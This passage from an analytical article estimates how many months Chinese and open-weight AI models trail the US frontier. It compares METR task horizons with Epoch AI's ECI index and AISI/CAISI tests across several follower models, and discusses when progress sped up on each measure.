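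The estimated lead also depends on what the test covers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.5, K3 was presumably less than eight months behind on this test, but the institutes gave no figure in months.

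K3 does far better on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Claude models, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training data would contain little about hacking. If so, a follower can be close behind on work the leader sells to everyone but much further behind on work it withholds. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary programming and research, which a follower could learn from the leader's outputs.

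Comparing open-weight with closed models gives nearly the same lag as comparing China with the United States. In the 17-benchmark analysis, counting only Chinese open-weight models hardly changed the results for the period after July 2024. Before then, American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama were ahead of the Chinese ones. China's closed models don't seem to be far ahead of its open ones. In September 2025 Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.27 on the ECI, and an open-weight Qwen3 model from two months earlier scored 145.26.

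The date of an estimate matters because the lag changes over time. AISI's own tests put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 six to ten months behind, so its later range of 4 to 7 months means they caught up somewhat. Both ranges measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. To estimate how long Chinese models will take to match Mythos Preview, scaling01 extends the trend lines and gets 11 months from Mythos Preview's release, about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index.

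### The same followers on two measures

METR's horizons track the lead if they give roughly the same lag as another good measure for the same follower, and if followers with longer lags on one measure also have longer lags on the other. Agreement that Chinese models are behind is too weak a test, because every estimate in the table shows that. A fair comparison uses the same followers, release dates and definition of lag for both measures.

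Epoch AI published ECI scores, METR horizons and release dates with a comparison of the two measures, so this check is possible for seven followers. Each ECI lag below is measured from the date when the frontier's score first reached the follower's. The columns headed "line" interpolate between successive frontier models, on a logarithmic scale for horizons.

| Follower | Released | Horizon, plain crossing | ECI, plain crossing | Horizon, line | ECI, line |
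|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

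All lags are in months. Some horizon lags differ slightly from those calculated from METR's own files because Epoch dates o1 twelve days later and lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 54 minutes instead of 58.

For the five followers from 2025, the line method gives an average lag of 6.4 months on horizons and 6.1 months on the ECI. Each model's two lags differ by 1.1 months on average and 1.9 months at most, which is close agreement for measures this noisy. For Kimi K2 Thinking, METR's confidence interval corresponds to a lag between 5.6 and 13.2 months, and Epoch's interval for the ECI score corresponds to a lag between 6.5 and 10.3 months. The model's two lags, 8.6 and 6.8 months, differ by well under the width of either interval.

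Plain crossing agrees less well, mostly because of near-ties. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has an ECI score of 136.50, just above the 136.43 of OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024. If DeepSeek's model had scored a tenth of a point lower, its ECI lag would have been 6.3 months instead of 3.2. Four of the seven ECI lags are counted from o1 because no model beat its score for almost four months.

The measures agree less on which followers were further behind. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the frontier on both, but among the other four followers from 2025, the lag on one measure is a poor predictor of the lag on the other. Kimi K2 Thinking was furthest behind on horizons, and gpt-oss-120b was furthest behind on the ECI. Still, the lags grew over 2025 on both measures, as they did on the private and public tests in the 17-benchmark analysis.

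The only large disagreement is over Qwen2.5-72B, which lags by 18 months on horizons and four months on the ECI. It did slightly worse than the original GPT-4 on METR's tasks but scored higher than GPT-4o on the ECI. METR had trouble running the model properly, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

The rest of the disagreement comes from how slowly the frontier was moving. The frontier's ECI score rose by only 2.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a small error in a follower's score could change its estimated lag by a year. Epoch's interval for Qwen2.5-72B's score is consistent with a lag of anywhere from 4 to 28 months. Two measures of a lag are much more likely to agree when the frontier is improving quickly.

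The choice of followers matters as much as the choice of measure. In the summer of 2025, METR published a new horizon for only one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had a lag of about seven months. Eleven days before that model came out, Alibaba had released an open-weight Qwen3 model that was only 3.4 months behind on the ECI, but METR never published a horizon for it. Anyone who took METR's list as a record of the best open-weight models would have thought they were about twice as far behind as they were on the ECI.

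The two measures can also disagree about which of the leading models is ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a TH1.0 horizon of 289 minutes, which is 1.07 doublings longer than GPT-5's. At 165 days per doubling, that is a lead of almost six months. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored slightly higher, with 150.00 to Opus 4.5's 149.93. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record for the longest horizon for seven weeks but never held the ECI record.

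Anthropic's models generally do better on METR's software tasks than on an index that also includes science and mathematics. A horizon lead between two leading companies may therefore be mostly a lead in software work. This is less of a problem when comparing a Chinese follower with the frontier, because the frontier at each date is whichever company's model did best on the measure being used.

### Whether the agreement is built in

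If the ECI took METR's horizons as an input, some of the agreement would be automatic. The evidence suggests that it doesn't, but isn't conclusive, because Epoch AI doesn't say so explicitly in either of its comparisons. Epoch compares the index with METR's horizons as a separate measure, which would make little sense if the index included them. When scaling01 calculated an ECI score for Kimi K3, it used tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge, chess puzzles and agent work, but no METR horizon. The index also needs scores that run from 0 to 100%, and a horizon in minutes has no upper limit.

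Even if METR's horizons were an input, they would be one benchmark among many and could hardly alone make the estimates agree to within half a month on average. The 17-benchmark analysis does include them, so its private lag of 8 to 10 months is not independent support for METR's lags from 2025. CAISI's assessment uses none of METR's benchmarks, so it is independent in this sense.

The two measures also agree partly because both count lags from the release dates of the same small group of strong models. If a follower resembles the best models of late 2024 on nearly any test, its lag will be similar on all of them. This would be expected if a single general ability explained most of the differences between models, as the ECI assumes. The agreement is therefore evidence that METR's horizons reflect general progress, but only weak evidence that they capture anything specific to long tasks.

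### When the two measures sped up

Epoch AI also compared when progress accelerated on each measure. It took the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024. The frontier gained about 8 points a year before it and about 15 afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90%. The same method applied to METR's horizons gives a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

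The two breaks are dated half a year apart, and the ECI's 90% interval for its break, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before METR's break. The size of the ECI speed-up is even less certain. Its interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate, which includes METR's 1.4. Because so few models set records, either date could have moved by months if one model had been released earlier or scored differently. Epoch thinks the two roughly agree, and both breaks fall near the arrival of reasoning models in autumn 2024.

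On Epoch's figures, if a follower had stayed the same number of ECI points behind, its lag in time would have shrunk by almost half after the break. If it had stayed the same number of doublings behind on METR's scale, its lag would have shrunk by less than a third. So if Chinese developers had kept a constant distance on both scales, their lag in time would have shrunk more on the ECI than on METR's horizons.

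Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found a speed-up on three measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons. On both of these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Models improved at a steady rate on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have been training models for. METR's horizons and the ECI therefore resemble each other partly because both lean towards the kinds of task developers have concentrated on.

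### A horizon for GLM-5.2

The most useful addition to this evidence would be a METR horizon for GLM-5.2, because AISI and CAISI have already estimated its lag in four ways. The model came out in June 2026 and is probably weak enough for TH1.1 to measure. If it is four months behind on METR's tasks, as it is on short hacking tasks, its horizon should be about 12 hours, like Opus 4.6's. If it is six months behind, as in CAISI's overall assessment, its horizon should be about five hours, the longest METR had measured by the start of 2026. If it is 8 to 10 months behind, as on private tests, its horizon should be about three hours, close to GPT-5's.

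METR's confidence intervals in that range are narrow enough to distinguish a three-hour horizon from a twelve-hour one, but probably not from a five-hour one. Measuring GLM-5.2's horizon could therefore show whether it is as close behind in software as it is in hacking, but determining whether the lead is six months or eight would require measuring several trailing models.
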